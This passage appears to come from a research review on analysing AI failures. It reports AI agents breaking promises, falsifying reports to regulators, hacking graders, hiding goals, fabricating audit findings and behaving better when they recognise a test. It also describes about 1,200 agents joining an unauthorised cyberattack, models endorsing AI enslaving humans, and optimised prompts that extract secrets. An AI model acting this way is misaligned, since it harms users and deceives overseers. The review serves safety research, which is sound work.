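Experiments with teams of AI agents provide some of the numbers that hazard analysis lacks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same programming jobs. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, and all nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models this way, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

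One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them brings the average cost to

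(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The results therefore show how the agents traded lives against money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

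The second job was to write a program that recommends popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer who had tested only single agents could not have predicted these gaps, and the gap on one job was a poor predictor of the gap on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in emergencies when each bystander leaves it to others to help. The coders tended to keep to their own modules, as managers usually want. As a result, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients.

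To test this explanation, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Averaged over the five models, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the teams' programs. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is good evidence that the behaviours explain most of the gap, but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them. The model that read the transcripts also knew each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. In the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so most of that gap must have another explanation.

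They also tried changing how the team worked. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification for the whole system | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder in charge of safety | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
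| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for making sure the finished program was safe, and could change any agent's files. This worked well in the sepsis task but made almost no difference in the news task, where the improvement could be chance. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made each agent more cautious, which would explain why it combined well with a safety lead. It did not lead agents to test more. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

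Teams running on Opus 4.1 showed a similar gap when they wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead more than closed it. Most of the other models had smaller gaps on this task. All the models came from one company, and both programming jobs were designed so that the safety goal conflicted with the business goal. The gap might be smaller where the two goals don't conflict.

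### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams had a common task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent a different user and made the users compete for something they shared. It compared these groups with a single coordinating agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where the separate agents could communicate.

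| Setting | What counts as success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of completed work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a software release | Value of merged code, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Patients calling a full clinic, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

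In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Much of that shortfall came from timing. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's working context at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs, because the agent had not read its messages. The sender had sent the request and the order was valid, but it was the wrong order. In STPA terms, this is a command given too early because feedback had not arrived. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when those runs were simply repeated. Letting only a designated lead check out hardly helped,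 with 47% succeeding.

In the computing-budget setting, by contrast, a lead helped at every group size. The problem there was that many agents did nothing. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's models. This looks like diffusion of responsibility again, although the larger groups also had different scenarios. A remedy for one kind of interaction may not help with another, so a designer has to identify which interaction is failing.

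More communication does not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents had a success rate of 81% when they could not message each other and 70% when they could, over the runs that both arrangements completed. Without messaging, they could still read shared notes about patients. Missing information was often not the problem. When Opus 5's agents failed to properly book a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. The agents often preferred a later day to displacing a routine appointment. Instructions that ruled out such alternatives, along with other guidance, raised success from 71% to 95% across all the clinic scenarios.

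Most of these results measure how well a group of users did, not whether anyone came to harm. Nine of the meal and travel scenarios involved safety, such as one where a user had to eat early because of medication, and the coordinator did better in those too. The comparison also favours the coordinator because it has every user's request from the start. People who each bring their own agent may have no coordinator.

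### Cascades

In a cascade, each part's output changes what the next part does, though each part may respond acceptably to what it receives. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop of this kind around their coding agent. The agent explains the code it writes, and a human reviewer who reads the explanation tends to confirm it rather than judge the code independently. The accepted code then becomes part of what the agent reads before its next task, and part of what the company's tests treat as normal. If the agent has a systematic bias, each round makes the bias harder to notice. Carlucci and colleagues worked this out from public documents and have not confirmed that it happens in any company.

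Franco and Gershenson report that a cascade among agents has already happened. In a recent hacking incident, one agent opened an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 90% of the agents active on the board took part in a cyberattack, although they recognised it was outside their task. Franco and Gershenson compare this to the spread of a disease, and suggest asking whether a dangerous behaviour, once it appears, dies out or reaches most of the system.

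A simple model of infection shows why a test of one agent cannot answer that question. If each agent's messages reach n others, and each reader adopts the behaviour with probability p, then one agent passes it on to an average of R = np others. When R is below 1, a behaviour that begins in one agent reaches an average of

1 / (1 − R)

agents in all, including the first. When R is above 1, it can spread through most of the system. The formula assumes that every message finds new readers and that they decide independently.

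| Readers per agent | Chance that a reader adopts the behaviour | R | Average number of agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | Can reach most of the system |

A tester who examined one agent would record the same 2% in all three cases.

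## What would count as a failure mechanism in an AI system?

Hardware engineers can often identify the mechanism behind a failure. For example, they may trace a cracked solder joint at a chip's corner to swings in temperature. Saying that an AI system gave a false answer because it is "misaligned" explains much less, since the word doesn't identify what went wrong or what to change.

### A standard borrowed from hardware

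The account of the solder joint meets four requirements that a claim about an AI system should also meet before anyone calls it a mechanism.

- It names where the failure arises. This may be a computation inside the model, a step in its training or a part of the system around it.
- It names what drives the failure.
- It states the conditions in which the failure appears and those in which it doesn't.
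- When someone changes the driver and leaves everything else alone, the failure changes in the way the claim implies.

Four statements about the maintenance assistant illustrate the difference.

| Statement | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| The assistant showed a superseded procedure. | A failure mode, the form the failure took |
| Superseded procedures appear more often for pumps than for valves. | A correlation |
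| The assistant hallucinates. | A label |
| The document store removes old versions at midnight, so an earlier search can return one. | A proposed mechanism |

An engineer can learn what to try only from the last statement. On average, an old procedure stays in the store for 12 hours after its replacement appears if the store is updated daily, and for half an hour if it is updated hourly. If replacements and searches are spread evenly over the day, switching from daily to hourly updates should reduce failures by a factor of 24. If failures only halve, most of the remaining ones have another cause.

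Published lists often mix these categories. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels, from technical components to networks and governance, and give "failure mechanisms" for each. Their list includes incorrect predictions and privacy violations, which are failure modes by this standard. Stale memory is closer to a mechanism, because an engineer can refresh the memory and see whether the failures stop.

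### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers now use "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds.

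In the same study, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. Insecure code was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment by itself, and the context in which the assistant supplied it mattered.

A test of the trained skill would miss the problem. A tester who checked the first model's code would find security flaws and report a coding defect, but would have no reason to ask what the model thinks of humans. Nobody could tell which copy would misbehave elsewhere by reading the code in the two training sets, because the code was the same. Broader tests can also miss the problem if they don't include the trigger for it. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a version to write insecure code only when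 a certain phrase appeared, and it gave misaligned answers to other questions only when that phrase was present.

Later work looked for the cause inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's internal activity before and after the narrow training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity into many patterns, called features. The feature with the strongest influence was one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a direction in the internal activity of one misaligned model and removed it from others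 trained on different harmful data, which greatly reduced their misbehaviour.

These experiments come close to meeting the standard. The researchers located a pattern of activity, identified the kind of training that strengthens it, and changed the failure by strengthening and weakening the pattern. Both tests matter because causing bad answers by strengthening the pattern shows only that it can produce them, and the model may normally produce them in another way. If weakening the pattern also prevents bad answers, it is probably part of how the model normally produces them.

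The conditions are less clear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards, and that the changes in activity on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on unrelated test prompts. Both results are consistent with narrow training changing something the model already had, but they are correlations. Trying different learning schedules produced no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well while behaving better elsewhere.

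Earlier training may also affect how a model responds to harmful training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for beneficial traits through reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely. After harmful training, its results fell by 0.26 points less than a comparison model's on three broad alignment tests, and by 0.07 points less on two health tests. The comparison model had received no such reinforcement learning, so the benefit might have come from the extra training in general rather than the beneficial traits. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers rewarded misbehaviour in models that had already been through character training, which teaches a model certain values and preferences. Egregious emergent misalignment stayed at or below 0.5% after every run. A developer who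 assumed the 20% rate found in GPT-4o would have overestimated the problem at least fortyfold, although the tests were different.

### Reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores the model's output. The model might learn to do the task, or it might learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. Both strategies produce the same output when the grader rewards what the developers want.

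Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, two terms that people often confuse. Reward-hacking means taking actions that earn a high score but that the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high score and acting on it. A simple program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, though it has no concept of a reward. If a model considers cheating on a programming test but solves the problem honestly because it decides a grader would catch the cheating, it is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. In this report's terms, reward-hacking is a failure mode and reward-seeking is a candidate mechanism for it.

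Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this candidate in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how an AI system behaves, so the models had no example to imitate. If both copies follow the user, they write in opposite styles, and those styles are swapped if both follow the grader.

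The researchers had first tried describing only one party's preference. This failed because models inferred that the other parties would want the same thing. The researchers also did not want to state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one of their examples, a model chose the user's preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

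Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly ranked the grader slightly ahead of the user for the model trained to please the user. They attribute this error to weak training of that model, which had leaned towards the grader from the start, rather than to a flaw in the method.

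They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. One test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

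| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reversing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Before it saw any documents, the late version already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so the main change was that it kept its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, also showed a small gap in the early version and a large one in the late version.

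For coding style, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each version and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The preference for the grader over each of users, leaders and an invented European law grew during the run. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the simple explanation that later versions absorb documents better. The growth in preference for the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

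This meets most of the standard for the late version of o3 on these tasks. The driver is what the model has learned about the grader, and changing that changed the behaviour. The experiment does not locate the process inside the model, but work at Anthropic that Højmark and colleagues describe makes some progress towards this. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Fable 5 represents easy-to-cheat environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When they pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training scores fell.

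Evidence that reinforcement learning causes reward-seeking is weaker, because the four versions came from a single run. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. With the same kind of training, the shift in Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 points to 15. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. It is therefore still unclear under what conditions such training produces reward-seeking.

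Knowing the mechanism would help developers choose a remedy. They usually respond to misbehaviour by training against it. If a model breaks promises because it has a poor grasp of honesty, more examples may help. But Højmark and colleagues warn that if it breaks them because it expects a good score, the training may teach it only where the grader checks for honesty, and it could keep breaking promises elsewhere.

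### Why training spreads a trait

A trait can become more common in training even if nobody rewards it. When the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, later generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, who use this example, show that an equation from evolutionary biology also describes the process in language models. Give each possible answer a trait score s, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

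change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s + average of ω × (change in s).

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait become more likely. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are flattering, and one training step makes each of them 10% more likely. Flattering answers then make up 44% of the total, and the covariance is 0.04, regardless of what the grader was scoring. The last term is zero for flattery because a flattering answer stays flattering after the step. That term can matter for traits measured inside the model, since training may change how the model represents them.

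To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the hints were right. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or were absent, wrong hints had almost no effect. With four options, as in their sample question, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so copying the hint beats guessing only if hints are right more often than that.

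This is one of the clearest examples of a training mechanism, because changing the driver made the failure appear or disappear. But the model had only half a billion parameters, and the task was simple.

The equation is less useful than its accuracy suggests. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features while a model learned to solve arithmetic word problems. The equation's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. But calculating ω required the model from both before and after the step, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. Soubki and colleagues say it does not forecast the course of training. They also found that for the first three to five steps, features associated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger and those associated with wrong answers generally weakened, and then the features levelled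 off. This pattern is a better candidate for a forecast than the equation.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified the framework in experiments with several training set-ups and models, which supports using it to describe changes in traits. Whether developers can use it to predict which kinds of training will produce a harmful trait is a separate question.

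One such prediction, which an earlier post, *Physics of RL*, derived from a toy model, is that more varied training favours reward-seeking. Suppose training includes 10,000 rewarded attempts. A trick that works in only one environment can be rewarded 10,000 times if all the attempts take place there, but only 100 times if they are spread evenly over 100 environments. A strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader will reward, can be rewarded 10,000 times either way. In the toy model, even a very rare strategy of this kind wins if the training is varied enough. The main condition, as a comment on the post points out, is that what the model learns in one environment must carry over to the others.

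The o3 experiment doesn't test this prediction, because its four versions differ in how much training they had, and nobody varied the mix of environments separately. A direct test would train two copies of one model with the same amount of compute, one on a few environments and one on many, and compare them using the contrasting documents. General strategies can also win for reasons unrelated to graders. According to *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), reinforcement learning can discourage a strategy that gives correct answers if it is less general than its rivals.

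### What interpretability has contributed

In 2025 and 2026, developers began to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, in safety assessments as well as in research. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it suppressed internal features connected with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. Testers who had looked only at the model's output would have somewhat overestimated how well it behaves.

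Højmark and colleagues describe a similar use with Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Reading the model's written reasoning could not have revealed those cases. But the 5% figure depends on the monitor's accuracy. If a monitor flags 5% of all episodes and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary ones, about two-fifths of the episodes it flags are false alarms.

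So far, this work has mainly helped assessors find hidden influences and test whether they matter. It has not given them a failure rate for the whole system. Steering provides the best evidence of cause, but it needs controls because steering strongly enough in almost any direction can disrupt a model. Researchers should compare the suspected feature with others steered equally strongly, and check that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

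Researchers can also check an explanation by planting a flaw in a model, so that they know the right answer in advance. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included interpretability and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps, though a planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops on its own.

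Automated investigators need the same kind of check. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to question other models and find behaviours planted in their instructions. Under their first two scoring schemes, it learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They then scored investigations by comparing them in pairs and added models with no planted behaviour, which were needed to keep false alarms low. They also cite AuditBench, a separate benchmark on which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

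Researchers still disagree about what the parts of an explanation should be. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that single neurons are a good unit, in an essay summarised in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). In his audit of one model, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. But Li and Subramani found that the important neurons change from one example to the next. This makes single neurons harder to use as a unit, since a neuron can have a clear function and still explain only a few failures.

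### Objections

An explanation may be true but cover only some of the failures. Hardware engineers have the same problem with their models of single processes. The best response is to measure how many failures disappear when the suspected cause is suppressed. If suppressing a feature cuts bad answers from 20% to 5%, the feature matters for about three-quarters of them in that test, and the rest need another explanation. Even a good explanation may not apply to other tasks, as with diffusion of responsibility in the nine-agent teams.

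One behaviour may also have several causes. A model can keep a promise because it is honest or because it expects a grader to check. The contrasting documents can separate these two causes, but they can't show whether a model seeks a good score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour. To separate these motivations, a researcher would need a situation where they lead to different actions, such as one where a grader still gives scores but can no longer affect the model.

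Some of these explanations may not refer to anything inside the model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" to describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, without claiming that the model contains a corresponding part. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the current vocabulary is probably holding research back, and prefers to talk about computations inside the model that influence its actions. The two approaches are compatible. A description of behaviour can be the first step towards finding a mechanism, just as recording which solder joints cracked was, but it becomes a mechanism only when someone finds what to change.

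AI models also change within months. Chip technology changed too, and physical models went out of date, but a new AI model may differ from the last in ways that nobody has listed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven traits to detect emergent misalignment as it develops. It identifies the three most useful traits for each of three models, and the sets have none in common. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever a change affects, and an experiment on a mechanism can be repeated like any other test. Repeating one can take considerable work, since the coding-style experiment needed 36 trained copies for each version of o3.

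Nobody can show that a list of failure mechanisms is complete, in hardware or in AI, but engineers can keep count of the failures that no known mechanism explains. A rising count suggests the list is missing something. This only works for failures that people notice. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare, and warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may turn evident failures into hidden ones. Training a model against an internal monitor's alarms could likewise hide failures from the monitor, a risk that hardware engineers never had to protect their instruments from.

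## Can knowledge of mechanisms predict AI failures that have not been seen?

After a failure, people can usually find an explanation that fits it. Suppose a maintenance assistant has shown outdated procedures twelve times. One engineer blames the document store, which removes old versions only at midnight, and another blames the language model's old training data. Both explanations fit all twelve cases. If the store switches to hourly updates, the first engineer expects about a twenty-fourth as many failures, and the second expects as many as before. An explanation of past failures gives no assurance about future ones until someone tests it on a prediction like this.

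### Extrapolating from near misses

Developers test a model on thousands or millions of inputs, but users may send it billions, so some failures are too rare to appear in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular bad behaviour. A model that refuses a question 999 times in 1,000 will probably pass a single test, but its elicitation probability of 0.001 shows that it can fail.

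Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

log(−log p(n)) = c − d log n,

where c and d are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size, and the formula implies that it will do so again with every tenfold increase. The forecast is then about 1 in 32,000 for the worst query in 10,000, and about 1 in 2,400 for the worst in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which the highest values follow such a line.

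To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for at least 10,000 queries. They also varied a model's standing instructions, called system prompts, and gave it multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions such as seeking power. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors are averaged on a logarithmic scale, then converted to factors.

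| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful answer | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice, where no test prompt had made it the likelier one | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
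| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

Most of the probabilities in the row with the 50-fold error were tiny, which makes the error less alarming. The forecasts in that row were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind. In a smaller test that counted any useful answer instead of one exact sentence, the typical error for the highest probability was also 1.5-fold.

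The method extrapolates a pattern without using any information about why a query causes a failure, so it works only if the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models.

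Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into random noise, curvature in a tail that is assumed to be straight, and the effect of rare kinds of input that the test lacks. They illustrate the third with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts end in text that a computer optimised to break the model. A random sample of 44 prompts will miss all of these about 87% of the time, and a line fitted to the scores of the other prompts gives no information about them. Knowledge of mechanisms can help here, because an analyst who knows that optimised text exploits a separate weakness can add such prompts to the test, even if nobody has yet seen one in use.

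Their own remedy is to fine-tune the model until its highest test scores predict its highest scores in use. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and about 3 on the toxic prompts. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to fail in places the score doesn't cover, so they checked whether the model now leaked the password later in its replies. In 8,064 longer replies, the original version of a larger model leaked the password 388 times and the retrained version never did. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

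A developer may also want to know the chance of a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate such chances in 1953. If 1,000 test sessions contain ten kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 10/1,000, or 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than one based on Good's estimate. This method needs no causal model, but it gives only the probability of a new kind of failure, which could be a badly formatted file or a deleted database. For the limit to apply to real use, the test sessions must resemble that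 use or differ from it in a known way.

### Ability profiles

Another approach predicts success on new tasks from the abilities those tasks require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales, which include logical reasoning, several areas of knowledge and the ability to model other minds. A language model used written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on how much of each ability they demand, from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. In the paper's example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is below the level the task demands.

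For each of 15 language models, they trained a statistical model to estimate the chance of success on a question from its demand levels. They scored each statistical model by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the language model's average benchmark score, because that gives every question the same chance.

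The result was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. Predicted success rates differed from actual ones by about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points on average, respectively. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The demand levels therefore seem to describe something about the tasks that carries over to new ones.

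Zhou and colleagues describe this as causal explanation and prediction, but their experiment does not establish causation. The statistical model learned which demands go with failure, and a demand can go with failure without causing it. A direct test would rewrite questions to raise one demand while holding the others fixed, then check whether success falls as the profile predicts. It is also unclear how well the method works for newer models. On new benchmarks, accuracy fell most for the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The most capable of these in the study was OpenAI's o1. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, which could reduce the amount of testing needed but does not show whether the demands cause failure.

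A profile of a model's abilities is most useful for safety when harm requires a certain ability. It could help predict whether a model can complete a new step in a cyberattack. It could not have predicted that a late version of o3 would break its promises when it expected a grader to reward it for doing so, because the model was able to keep them. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for tendencies, but their experiments cover only abilities.

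### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Quantitative risk modeling starts from a harm and works back through the steps that lead to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks. Analysts choose an attack scenario and divide it into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They use past attacks and expert review to estimate the risk without AI. Then they use a model's scores on hacking benchmarks to estimate how much AI raises each step's chance of success.

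*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains how analysts combine the steps. They turn the experts' estimates for each step into a range of plausible values. A computer then repeatedly draws a random value from each range and combines them, and the results form a range for the whole attack. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, carries the experts' stated uncertainty through to the answer, but it doesn't correct errors that the experts share.

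An invented attack with four steps shows how much that matters. If each step succeeds 20% of the time and the steps are independent, the attack succeeds in

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 0.16% of attempts. Now suppose the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are unrelated, some will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of four. If the experts have underestimated AI in general, every step may really succeed 40% of the time. The attack then succeeds on 2.56% of attempts, sixteen times the estimate.

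Dependence between the steps can distort the result even when each estimate is right. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 35% of the time, while the other half succeed 5% of the time. The average for each step is still 20%, but the attack now succeeds in

(0.35⁴ + 0.05⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.0075,

or 0.75% of attempts, nearly five times the first answer. Attackers who get past the first step are mostly skilled, so their chance at the second is 31%, not 20%. Experts therefore have to estimate each step for attackers who have completed the earlier ones. The cyber models use Bayesian networks, diagrams of probabilities that can represent such links, but somebody still has to supply the numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that an attack on one system can spread to connected ones, which a model of a single target leaves out.

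Of the three approaches, this one describes causes most explicitly, but most of its numbers come from judgement. In a Delphi study of one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates separately, then revised them after seeing anonymous feedback. The analysts also tried using language models to generate more estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can at least refer to decades of incident records. For biological weapons, it considers expert panels the critical source of estimates of how much AI helps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) expects evaluations and experiments to eventually replace some of this judgement.

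*Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a way to evaluate whether panels of language models can substitute for human panels. Model panels are cheap to run, but their members may make the same errors, as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did in their forecasts.

Analysts turn to experts because they have few records of the harm, which also makes the final estimate hard to check. But they can check individual steps, for example by measuring how often people with AI help find a flaw in unfamiliar software, and correct their model before a full attack happens.

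### Stress tests as accelerated tests

Chip makers use heat to fit years of ageing into weeks, and AI testers can do something similar. Pan and colleagues list three ways to accelerate a test: more use in less time, harder inputs and a worse environment. Sending a year's ordinary requests in one day requires no conversion if the requests are independent, because each request is as hard as before. With hostile prompts or faulty tools, testers need an acceleration factor:

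failure rate in use = failure rate under stress / acceleration factor.

This calculation is valid only if the stress produces failures from the same causes and in the same proportions as ordinary use, and if the factor holds for the model under test. The same condition applies when chip makers choose an activation energy.

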